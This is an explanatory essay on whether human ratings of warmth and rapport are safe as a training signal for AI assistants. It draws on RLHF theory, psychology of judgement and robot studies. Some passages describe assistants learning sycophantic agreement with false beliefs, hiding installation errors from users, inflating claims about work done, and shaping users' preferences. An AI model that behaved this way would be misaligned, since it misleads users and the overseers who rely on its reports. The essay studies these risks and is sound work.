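# Can human ratings of warmth and rapport safely be used to train AI assistants?

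## What ratings of warmth are and how they enter training

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that learn to write by predicting what text comes next. After this first training, a model tends to continue a question rather than answer it, so developers train it further, partly using human judgement. People compare answers, press a thumbs-up button or leave a heart, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people liked. People like correct and useful answers, but they also like friendliness and feeling understood. The dispute is over what happens to users when developers train on these last two preferences as well.

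Suppose a user writes late at night that they have had a cold for a week, feel miserable and alone, and plan to take some antibiotics left over from last winter. One answer offers sympathy, approves of the plan and falsely assures them that the antibiotics should help. The other offers no sympathy and says only that viruses cause colds, that antibiotics do not act on viruses, and that a doctor should look at a cold that will not clear. A rater has to pick one. A rater who knows about viruses will probably pick the second answer, perhaps reluctantly, but one who does not, or who imagines being the ill person, may well pick the first. Either way, the developer learns only which answer the rater picked.

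Warmth can conflict with honesty in ordinary human relationships. People soften difficult truths and tell white lies to preserve a bond, and they find it harder to be blunt when a friend is struggling (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*).

### Warmth, competence and rapport

Psychologists largely agree that people judge one another mainly on two dimensions, warmth and competence. *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, defines warmth as perceived intent, which covers whether someone seems friendly, sincere and trustworthy. Competence is perceived ability, which covers whether they seem intelligent, skilled and effective. The stereotype content model rates social groups on both dimensions, and a group can be high on one and low on the other. In all 19 nations that researchers had studied,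 people saw the rich as capable but cold and the old as warm but not very capable.

People judge warmth before competence and give it more weight. In one study of 200 trait words, warmth carried a weight of 0.58 in people's overall evaluations and competence 0.42. When people judge an individual, their ratings of warmth and competence also rise together, though only modestly (a halo effect), so a rater who finds the antibiotics answer kind may credit it with more medical sense than it has. However, Fiske and colleagues report that people treat nice behaviour as weak evidence of character, because even a nasty person can be nice when it benefits them. It is much less clear whether users discount nice behaviour from software in the same way. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) found in nine studies that people judge AI systems on both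 dimensions, and that systems whose goals match human interests seem warmer.

Rapport is a property of an interaction rather than of a person. *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) divides it into mutual attentiveness, positivity (friendliness and caring) and coordination, the sense of being in step. In this account, attentiveness and positivity matter most between strangers. People can fake the nods and friendly phrases that signal both, so someone who feels no interest can still leave the other person with a feeling of rapport. Coordination matters more later, and it is harder to fake because it depends on being able to take the other person's perspective. A rater who scores a single reply is in something like a first meeting, so the score depends mostly on the components that are easiest to imitate.

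Researchers often measure the warmth of written text by its wording. Ibrahim and colleagues used the metric SocioT Warmth, which compares a passage's probability after a phrase such as "The friend said" with its probability after "The stranger said". A high score means that the text resembles talk between people who are close. The metric does not measure good intent, and a model can use such wording with a false claim as easily as with a true one.

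Researchers call it sycophancy when friendly wording turns into agreement that the user should not get. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used the term for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) narrowed it to inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The narrower definition is more useful because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Under it, the kind answer is sycophantic in approving the antibiotics, but not in acknowledging that a week-long cold is miserable.

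### What a warmth questionnaire asks

Robot researchers have asked people about warmth directly for years, so their questionnaires show what an explicit warmth rating looks like. A common one is the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS). According to HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024), people see 18 words and answer the question "how closely are the words below associated with the category robots?" Six of the words measure warmth (happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate, emotional), six measure competence (capable, responsive, interactive, reliable, competent, knowledgeable), and six measure discomfort.

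Researchers adapt the question to the machine being rated. Sievers (2025), in *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom*, asked German ninth-graders how well each word fitted their perception of a robot that had just used ChatGPT to teach them. They rated each word from 1 to 5, so the six words for each dimension gave a total between 6 and 30. Competence scored around 24, although the robot often failed to understand what the pupils said.

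The scale's developers define warmth as whether another being intends to help or harm. Of the six warmth words, only "compassionate" is closely related to that intention. "Happy", "emotional" and "organic" describe a being with an inner life, which could intend either. The database's reviewers marked the scale down because they judged that its final items do not capture warmth as the developers define it. So even a scale designed to measure warmth may mostly measure liveliness.

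### From a comparison to a trained assistant

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three methods used in post-training, the later stages of a model's training. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from judgements about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it practises on tasks such as mathematics where success can be checked. Ratings of tone enter through preference fine-tuning, which Lambert describes as largely about style.

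*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a person reads two or more sampled answers to a prompt and marks the better one. In its running example, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa in a full sentence and advised checking recent sources, and the rater preferred that answer. It was correct, but it was also longer, more courteous and more careful, and the label "preferred" does not show which of these qualities led to the choice.

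Next, the developer fits a reward model, often a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Write r(A) for the number it assigns to answer A. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, turns two such scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

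Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the kind answer about antibiotics, the best-fitting score for that answer is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than the other answer's. Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can reveal only the gaps between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model has no zero point below which an answer counts as bad. A mistaken answer that raters prefer to a cold one gets a higher score in the same way as a good answer that they prefer to a poor one.

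Finally, the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that score well. Pushed without limit, the assistant would come to exploit whatever the reward model overrates, so the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity to maximise becomes:

average reward − τ × (KL divergence from the starting model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and τ sets how heavily drift from the starting model is penalised. At the exact optimum, the odds of giving answer A rather than B equal the starting odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / τ). If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the gap of 0.41 leads the trained assistant to give the kind, mistaken answer 60 percent of the time when τ is 1, which matches the raters, and 98 percent of the time when τ is 0.1. Real training only approximates the optimum,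 and the penalty does restrain it. But a light penalty turns a modest majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour, even if no rater felt strongly.

Commercial developers combine several such scores in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists among the considerations whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each score shapes the resulting assistant. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for what developers care about.

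### What each kind of feedback measures

In the classic approach, developers recruit annotators to compare answers, typically under written guidelines, and ask which answer is more helpful. They don't ask about warmth. To see what annotators favor in practice, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a helpfulness dataset published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, including "truthful", "empathetic" and "friendly", and used the labels to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

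The newest test finds a similarly modest effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored answers in three preference datasets for how much they validated the user. The share of cases where the preferred answer was more validating exceeded the share where it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Neither study isolates warmth, which is different from validation. But both show that when people judge which answer is better, their choices partly reflect social approval, to a degree that depends on who is judging and what the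 developer asks them to judge.

Users who click to react to a chatbot's messages have a real stake in the conversation but no guidelines to follow. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on the heart reactions that users of its chatbot can leave. Only about 0.1 percent of messages receive one. Hearts are most common in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bond with the AI, and users often leave one as a happy way to close a chat. Because users react to a single answer rather than comparing two, a classifier predicts the probability that an answer will receive a heart. Meta's researchers chose hearts as a proxy for satisfaction, but they concede that using their heart model alone would give too much weight to a narrow dimension, mainly positive tone. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a broader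 signal. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong, though it added thumbs data to the training of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy.

Developers can also record behaviour without asking for an opinion, such as whether a user keeps talking, how the next message sounds, or whether the user returns the next day. These signals also reflect warmth, though they seem more objective than hearts. Han and colleagues found that a ten-point rise in a new user's share of hearts went with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. This is a correlation, and cheerful people may do more of both. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) provides better evidence from a computer game in which people chose between playing another round with their AI partner and playing one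 alone. Perceived warmth predicted their choice even after accounting for the points they had earned. *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge, 2020) reports much the same result for robots. People may return because an assistant solved their problem, because they enjoyed its company, or because the problem is still there, so a return visit is ambiguous.

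Direct ratings are the only one of the four human signals that measures warmth on purpose. Examples include RoSAS and the two five-point questions McKee and colleagues asked their players about how "warm" and how "well-intentioned" a partner seemed. A developer can get a similar effect without human raters by instructing a language model to reward empathy or supportiveness when it grades responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues study such grading instructions and warn that they can end up rewarding deference. An advantage of deliberate measures is that the developer knows they include warmth and can set its weight, whereas with annotators' choices, clicks and return visits, someone has to work out afterwards how much of the score was warmth.

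These signals can affect a model without entering the reward. Before a release, OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small group of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts, alongside other checks, to decide which models to release. A company that repeatedly ships the candidate users like best is selecting for warmth, though more slowly than if it put these signals in the reward.

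### Whether to be warm, and whether to trust the rating

Whether assistants should be warm is a separate question from whether ratings of warmth are a sound thing to train on. Lambert gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one calls the reaction normal and suggests doing a single practice run and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. The warmer reply is arguably more useful, and nothing in it is false. Someone can want assistants to write like that and still distrust the ratings, because when a rater prefers the warmer reply, we can't tell from the rating whether they preferred its tone or its advice. Developers can also make a model warm in other ways, such as by writing warm, accurate answers for it to imitate.

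Evidence about the effects of warmth does not automatically settle whether ratings of warmth are a good training signal, or the reverse. Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer by training them on rewritten answers, without using preference ratings, so the errors they found afterwards are evidence about the harmful effects of warmth itself. If a study showed that raters reward empty sympathy, it would reveal a problem with the ratings without weakening the case for kindness.

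On a reasonably strict reading, a warmth rating is safe to use if users do not become worse informed, worse served or more dependent on the assistant as a developer optimises harder for the rating. A rating that tracks helpfulness well among today's answers could still fail this test. Checking requires outcome measures, which record what happened to the user rather than how the exchange felt. In the case of the person with the cold, the rater who chose between the two answers could not have known these outcomes. Someone would have to find out a week later whether the person still believes antibiotics cure colds, whether they took the pills, whether they saw a doctor if they needed one, and whether they now turn to the assistant for comfort each time they fall ill instead of calling a friend.

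## Why training on a rating can reward the appearance of understanding

A rater comparing the two answers about antibiotics has to infer how much good each will do from how confident and kind it sounds and how well it fits the question. Psychologists describe such inferences with the lens model. Egon Brunswik developed the model from an analogy by Fritz Heider to explain how people perceive things like size and distance.

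### Judging through cues

*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model's parts. A judge wants to know a criterion they cannot observe, such as tomorrow's weather, and infers it from cues they can observe, such as today's temperature. A cue's validity is how closely it tracks the criterion, and its utilisation is how closely the judge's verdicts follow the cue. Accuracy is the correlation between the verdicts and the criterion. It suffers when a judge relies on a cue with little validity or neglects one with high validity.

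In a 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to an inkblot test. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47, so the estimates were informative but often far off. The researcher could judge their accuracy only because he had the IQ scores. A developer who collects ratings of answers usually has the ratings and the features of the answers that may have influenced them, but no equivalent of the IQ test to check the ratings against.

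Bernieri et al. (1996), in *Dyad Rapport and the Accuracy of Its Judgment Across Situations*, applied the lens model to rapport. Observers judged the rapport between a man and a woman in adversarial and cooperative settings, and the researchers compared the visible behaviours that went with rapport to those that predicted the observers' judgements. The behaviours that indicated rapport changed with the setting, but in both settings observers saw rapport where people were expressive. Their judgements were more accurate in the cooperative setting, where expressiveness was a better guide to rapport.

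This habit may be widespread. Matsumoto, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Judgments of Rapport*, describe an earlier study in which Greek and American observers mostly based their ratings on the same behaviours. Both groups relied on smiling and expressiveness, which were poor guides to rapport in those conversations, and underused better cues.

If raters of AI answers are similar, they will keep trusting a cue after it has stopped being informative. Between people, a remark like "you must be exhausted" is some evidence that the speaker has been listening. A language model can write it after any message that mentions a bad week, whether or not the rest of the answer deals with the antibiotics. Unlike a weather forecaster's verdict, which has no effect on the temperature, a rater's verdict also affects later answers. If raters favour a phrase, the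 assistant will use it more often, including in answers that show no understanding, so the phrase will lose validity.

### The halo effect

Asking raters only about accuracy or helpfulness does less to avoid the problem than developers might hope, because of the halo effect, in which an overall impression of someone influences judgements of their particular qualities.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed each of 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian lecturer. In one he was friendly and respectful towards students, and in the other cold and distrustful. The students then rated his looks, mannerisms and accent. Most found his looks appealing in the friendly version and irritating in the cold one. Another 34 students watched the films without sound and rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically in both, so the difference came from what he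 said.

Most of the students denied that liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent. Those who saw the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that these traits had made them like him less. A rater who is unaware of a bias cannot correct it just by trying to be fair.

The halo effect extends beyond matters of taste, such as looks and accent, to judgments of competence. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, a study of first impressions of a lecturer, people who had been led to expect a warm person judged him a more effective teacher than did people who expected a cold one. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment in which male students gave an essay higher marks if they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. These studies don't measure how large the halo effect is when someone checks a factual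 answer against a reliable source. It is likely to matter most when the rater cannot check.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant writes 16 answers to the same question and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. This procedure, called best-of-n sampling, is a simple stand-in for training, which also makes highly rated answers more common. Each answer has a usefulness U and a surface warmth S, meaning friendly wording considered apart from any good it does. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 across the answers, and their correlation is r. The rating is:

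rating = 0.6U + 0.8S

The rater cares about usefulness, but warmth has somewhat more influence on the score. The results depend heavily on r:

| Correlation r | Mean usefulness, best of 16 | Mean warmth, best of 16 | Mean usefulness, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1.45 | +1.60 | +2.66 |
| 0 | +1.06 | +1.41 | +1.94 |
| −0.5 | +0.49 | +1.22 | +0.90 |
| −0.8 | −0.15 | +1.17 | −0.27 |

Answers picked at random would have a mean usefulness of 0, so at r = −0.8 the developer would do better to ignore the ratings. At r = −0.5 the ratings still help, but a rater who cared only about usefulness would have picked answers with a mean usefulness of +1.77. Most of the possible improvement is lost, and a developer who checked only whether usefulness had risen would not notice.

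The figures come from a short calculation. If U and S are jointly normal, the highest of 16 ratings lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's usefulness is above average by that amount multiplied by the correlation between usefulness and the rating. For a general rating aU + bS, with a and b both positive, this gives:

mean usefulness of the chosen answer = 1.77 × (a + br) / √(a² + b² + 2abr)

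The square root is positive, so the sign depends only on a + br. Selection lowers usefulness when r is below −a/b, which is −0.75 here. If raters give usefulness at least as much weight as warmth, −a/b is −1 or lower, so selection can't lower usefulness, because no correlation is below −1. The threshold changes if answers vary more in one quality than the other. If the standard deviation of warmth is twice that of usefulness, the threshold is −0.375.

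The weights in this illustration don't come from a dataset. The illustration assumes normal distributions, independent answers, a rater who applies the same weights every time without error, and a correlation that stays fixed however strongly the developer selects. It also treats surface warmth as having no value in itself, so any benefit the user gets from sympathy has to count as part of U.

### Which questions put warmth and usefulness at odds

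For most questions, a strong negative correlation between warmth and accuracy would be surprising. Someone who asks how to convert a file can get an answer that is both friendly and right. The two conflict when the user has revealed a mistaken belief, because agreeing feels supportive but correcting the user is what helps.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse these cases without assuming normal distributions. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For any behaviour g, such as agreeing with a false belief, they prove that keeping the best of N answers changes its average level by:

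N × Cov(g, q^(N−1))

Here q is the share of the model's own answers that score no higher than the given one. Raising q to a high power leaves significant weight only on the top-scoring answers, so the behaviour becomes more common if it is overrepresented among them. Training with a KL penalty follows a similar rule, with an exponential of the reward in place of q^(N−1).

Under light optimisation, agreement increases if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if correcting answers have the higher average, so comparing the averages beforehand is not enough. The size of the increase also depends on the starting model. If it almost always corrects the user, there are few agreeing answers to select, and agreement barely increases.

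Shapira and colleagues trace the reward for agreement back to the raters. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one determines whether light training increases or reduces agreement. A small number of glaringly wrong answers that almost every rater rejects can outweigh a mild general preference for agreement. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, and reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth because the error is glaring. The nine mild preferences contribute about +0.41 each and the strong one about −4.60, so the average is slightly negative and light training would reduce agreement.

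They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Selecting more strongly for high scores made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Because corrections scored higher on most prompts, an overall average could look reassuring while a large minority of mistaken users got worse answers. The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation, and agreement is not warmth. But the finding shows that the sign of the effect varies between prompts, which a single value of r cannot show.

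They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person holds the misconception in the prompt. An independent annotator might know, for example, that antibiotics don't treat colds. Thumbs-up buttons and hearts collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

### Why a good correlation can go bad

The correlation r can change as training proceeds, so a developer who finds that it is comfortably positive among the assistant's present answers can't assume it will stay that way. In the worked example, a positive r would be enough, because r is fixed and selecting harder increases a gain or a loss without changing its sign.

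Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that made this concern concrete, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels are expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the human and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. Its score, which stood for true quality, rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the curve fitted this formula:

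true score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers chose the formula using tests with up to 1,000 candidate answers, and it then predicted the results with 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think true quality fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model learns that longer is better, and training pushes answers to lengths at which this is no longer true. They had seen models do this in other experiments. Ordinary random error cannot explain the fall. They show that if the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise,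 true quality must keep rising as the proxy rises, but more slowly.

The same could easily happen with warmth. In ordinary answers, one kind sentence may be a sign that the writer has thought about the user's situation, and a reward model will learn to give higher scores to answers that include one. No rater has compared answers with six kind sentences, so the data contains nothing to correct the reward model if it keeps raising the score for each one added.

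The correlation between warmth and usefulness can also change because answers have limited space. A weak model's careful answers are often both more considerate and more accurate than its careless ones, so warmth and usefulness rise together. Once training has removed the careless answers, the rest differ mainly in how they use their space, and another sentence of reassurance may replace the one about when to see a doctor. The rating formula contains the same trade-off, because if two answers have the same value of 0.6U + 0.8S, the warmer one must be less useful.

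Gao and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their experiment that matters a great deal for warmth. The large model both supplied the labels and defined true quality, so the experiment measured only how far the smaller models diverged from it and could not detect the large model's own errors. If human raters overvalue warmth, a reward model that reproduces their ratings perfectly will also score warmth too highly, and more data of the same kind will not help.

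### When even an honest rating misleads

The raters discussed so far were slightly at fault because they gave warmth too much weight. Ratings can also mislead when raters report exactly what they think.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers raters who see only part of what happened. In one example, an assistant gets an error while installing software and can redirect the error message so the user never sees it. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant didn't try to install anything or tried, failed and hid the error. If the user assumes the best when no error appears, hiding the error gets a better rating than showing it, and the assistant learns to hide errors.

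"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that training on feedback from raters who see only part of what an assistant does favours whatever looks best given the rater's beliefs. When this falls short of the best possible behaviour, the assistant must show at least one of two faults. Deceptive inflation makes results look better than they are. Overjustification sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, as when an assistant clutters its output with long logs to prove that it has been working. Both could plausibly occur in conversation. An assistant might inflate its work by telling a user that it has carefully considered an attached medical history when it has skimmed the first page, or overjustify by spending half the answer demonstrating concern.

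The proof assumes that raters choose, with some randomness, the option they expect to be better, and that their beliefs do not adapt as the assistant changes. The second assumption is more doubtful over the long run, since users who have been let down often enough may well learn to discount "I've carefully considered". Lang and colleagues note that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaves would not be misled, though they consider this unrealistic. If developers know what raters believe about the parts hidden from them, they can sometimes recover the raters' real preferences from the feedback, but in other cases no amount of feedback is enough.

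Even with full information, people also often choose in the moment what they would not choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this with a media platform that wants its users to be better off but can observe only their engagement. In the model, users can spend long sessions on the platform and get very little from them, and changes to the platform can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. Other changes increase both engagement and welfare, so whether more engagement is good for users depends on how the content changed to produce it.

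An assistant trained on conversation length or return visits is in much the same position as the platform. A person with a cold might come back every evening for reassurance, value each conversation at the time, and later wish they had called a doctor on the second day. The argument needs a reason to give the later judgement more weight than the earlier one, and that reason is not always obvious. Someone who spends an hour being comforted may still be content a month later with how they spent it.

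Asking people again after a month would catch some of these cases, as long as the assistant has not changed what they want in the meantime. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues extend the usual mathematics of decision-making to include people whose standards can change and AI systems that can influence the change. The same event can then be good by a person's earlier standards and bad by their later ones. They show that existing training methods may systematically encourage questionable influence in this setting. They also compare eight definitions of an aligned system and find that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

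A user may at first want to hear about mistakes in their essays, but after months of praise find correction unpleasant and give the flattering assistant top marks. Those marks are sincere and, by the user's present standards, right. Anyone who objects has to explain why the old standards should count, without condemning every teacher who has changed a pupil's taste. How much this matters for warmth ratings depends on the time span the signal covers. Rating a single answer does little to reward effects that take months to appear, but return visits and ratings of long conversations can reward them.

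### The case for leaving some warmth in the reward

Warmth is often part of the help an assistant gives, though all these arguments treat it as separate. People may mention a symptom that changes the advice if they feel at ease, and may stop reading if they feel judged. Matsumoto and colleagues review research on investigative interviews in which interviewers and outside observers both rated the rapport. The two groups' ratings agreed, and interviews with higher ratings produced more information. This is only a correlation, and a talkative interviewee may make an interview feel friendlier. The interviewees' own ratings were not related to the other ratings or to the information gained. This is a problem for AI developers, because their feedback often comes from the person being helped. Still, if warmth does lead people to share more, penalising it would make assistants less useful.

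A better assistant may also be able to sound warm without being less accurate. The two original answers about antibiotics forced the rater to choose between sympathy and accuracy, but a third could say that a week-long cold is miserable and that leftover antibiotics won't help. Most raters would presumably prefer it to either. If a model can reliably write such answers, selecting for warmth need not favour false ones. This works best for errors of fact, because any correction can be worded kindly. It works less well when users want agreement about a quarrel or a business plan, because being told they are wrong, however kindly, won't please them as much as being told they are right.

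A weak warmth signal may do very little harm. If the weight on warmth in the worked example falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the chosen answer has a mean usefulness of +1.70 even at r = −0.8, almost as much as a perfect rater would achieve. Selecting from two answers instead of 16 helps less, because mean usefulness at r = −0.8 is still slightly negative, at about −0.05. A cap, beyond which extra warmth adds no reward, would deal with the answer containing six kind sentences. But a developer can reduce the weight on warmth or cap its reward only after separating warmth from the rest of the rating, and an ordinary comparison gives just one overall verdict.

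Theory also supports limiting how far training can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no reliable gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The safe limit grows very slowly with M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiments, roughly doubles it.

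The experiments by Aouad and colleagues closely fitted the predicted dependence on M, and the pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Random errors tend to cancel out as data accumulate, but if most raters share a preference for warmth, more comparisons would only make the reward model reproduce that preference more precisely. Staying within the limit protects against quirks of the reward model but not against a bias shared by the raters.

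Small effects can also accumulate over successive versions. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the kind, mistaken answer about antibiotics, and the developer trains with the moderate penalty from the earlier calculation, τ = 1. One round multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5. Suppose also that each new version starts from the previous one and the raters' tastes stay the same. An assistant that began by giving the mistaken answer half the time will then give it 88 percent of the time after five rounds. Gao and colleagues recommend collecting fresh feedback between rounds, which helps when the reward model has drifted away from the raters. Fresh feedback would make no difference here, because the new raters would prefer the same answer.

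## Laboratory studies of robots and virtual agents

People who rate a chatbot's answer usually can't tell how much of its apparent understanding is real, and neither can a researcher who has only the ratings. It is easier to test whether ratings reflect real understanding with robots and animated characters, because an experimenter can hold constant what the machine can perceive and do while changing only how it moves, looks or sounds. If people's ratings then change, the reason cannot be that the machine understands them better.

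### Ratings of a scripted robot

In *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026) tested Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot with a movable head, a rotating base and antennae, but no facial expressions. A hundred adults in the United States and Britain watched ten online clips of the robot, each about ten seconds long. In each clip, it moved and made wordless sounds meant to express one emotion, without responding to anyone. Viewers picked the emotion from a wheel of 20, rated how positive and how intense it was, and scored the robot from 1 to 7 on a list of traits.

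Viewers named the robot's intended emotion 30.5 percent of the time, well above the 5 percent expected from guessing, but most of the success came from a few clips. They recognised anger 82 percent of the time, love 1 percent and disgust never. Their ratings of the robot's sociability still varied widely, from 5.07 when it acted amused to 2.66 when it acted angry. Their ratings of how alive and humanlike it seemed varied little, from 3.02 to 3.44.

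The ratings depended on what viewers thought they saw, which was often not what the designers intended. About three-quarters of viewers gave the love clip a negative label, and even more gave the pleasure clip one. This is probably one reason the five clips meant to be positive scored, on average, only half a point higher on sociability than the five meant to be negative. When Rogel and colleagues used viewers' own judgements of how positive a clip was, on a scale from 0 to 100, warmth ratings were 0.32 higher for each extra ten points.

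Viewers could be expected to rate an angry robot as less friendly, and fairly so, since anger gives some reason to expect hostility. Lower ratings of trustworthiness are harder to justify, because the robot in the clips made no statements and performed no task, so viewers had no evidence about whether anyone should rely on it. Yet the sociability score averaged ratings for "warm", "likeable", "friendly" and "trustworthy", and these were so consistent (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect) that the researchers could treat them as one quality. A developer who trained an assistant on a score like this, believing that it measured friendliness, would also be training the assistant to seem trustworthy, whether or not it had become more reliable.

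Viewers were somewhat more cautious in rating trust than warmth. Clips that seemed 50 points more positive were rated about 1.6 points higher on warmth but only 0.6 points higher on trust. The averaged score hides this difference, which is a reason to keep trust as a separate question.

Viewers didn't need Reachy Mini's help with anything, so they could judge it only by its manner. People might give manner less weight if they had a problem and could see whether the robot solved it. But paid annotators who compare answers to a stranger's question are in much the same position as these viewers, because the advice won't affect them.

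### Robots that make way

People also respond to small movements when they share a room with a robot. Senft, Satake and Kanda (2020), in *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, built a mock shop in a Japanese laboratory, where 23 people collected groceries in aisles 95 centimetres wide while a robot shop clerk came the other way. The robot always moved aside for the shopper. In half the rounds it also turned its body 60 degrees towards the shopper just before they passed, as people do in narrow spaces. A person who turns makes more room to pass, but the robot was roughly round, so its turn freed almost no space.

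Shoppers rated the robot on the six warmth words of the RoSAS questionnaire. The turn had a very large effect, accounting for about 60 percent of the variation in warmth that remained after the researchers set aside the other movement they tested and stable differences between shoppers. People described the turning robot as kind and caring, and one shopper nodded to it only when it turned. Some felt watched instead. The robot detected the shopper and gave way in every round, so the higher ratings did not reflect a greater ability to do either.

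In the other movement, the robot rolled forward along the wall rather than stopping to wait. This also made it seem warmer, though the effect was much smaller, but people did not like it more. Several participants thought it was in a hurry. Senft and colleagues suggest that warmth ratings rose without an increase in liking because two of the six warmth words, "organic" and "emotional", reflect how alive a robot seems, not how friendly. A developer using such a scale could reward liveliness that users don't enjoy.

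All the shoppers were Japanese, and the researchers caution that customs about personal space differ between cultures. The same turn might seem less considerate or more intrusive elsewhere. Developers who pool ratings from many countries may be averaging the views of people who interpret the same behaviour differently.

*Toward understanding social cues and signals in human–robot interaction* (Fiore, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2013) came closer to measuring whether people feel understood. In this American experiment, 74 students each walked repeatedly down a hallway towards a wheeled robot called Ava. Sometimes Ava slowed down and left room for the student to pass first, and sometimes it sped up and cut across in front of them. The researchers measured social presence rather than warmth, using statements such as "Ava found it easy to understand me". Social presence is the sense of being in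 the company of another social being.

Students rated statements about what the robot Ava noticed and understood on a five-point scale. The ratings averaged 3.64 when Ava was programmed to give way in a hallway and 3.20 when it was programmed to cut across. Students took the robot's politeness as a sign that it understood them. They didn't rate the polite version higher on everything, since they thought that they themselves understood Ava slightly better when it cut across (3.87 against 3.75).

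On average, it made no difference whether Ava's head faced the student, faced the way it was going or switched between the two. Fiore and colleagues think this may be because Ava had a head but no face, which made its gaze hard to see. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to gaze in general.

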